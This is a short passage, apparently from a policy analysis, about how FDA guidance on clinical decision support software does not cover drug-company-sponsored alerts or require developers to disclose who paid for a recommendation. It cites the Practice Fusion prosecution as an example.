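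The rules have a similar gap on commercial influence. The FDA's guidance does not address the labelling of decision support that a drug company distributes or pays others to distribute. Prosecutors punished Practice Fusion for taking payments, but the criteria for exempt software do not require a developer to disclose who paid for a recommendation. A sponsored alert that listed several reasonable treatments and cited real studies might meet all four criteria.
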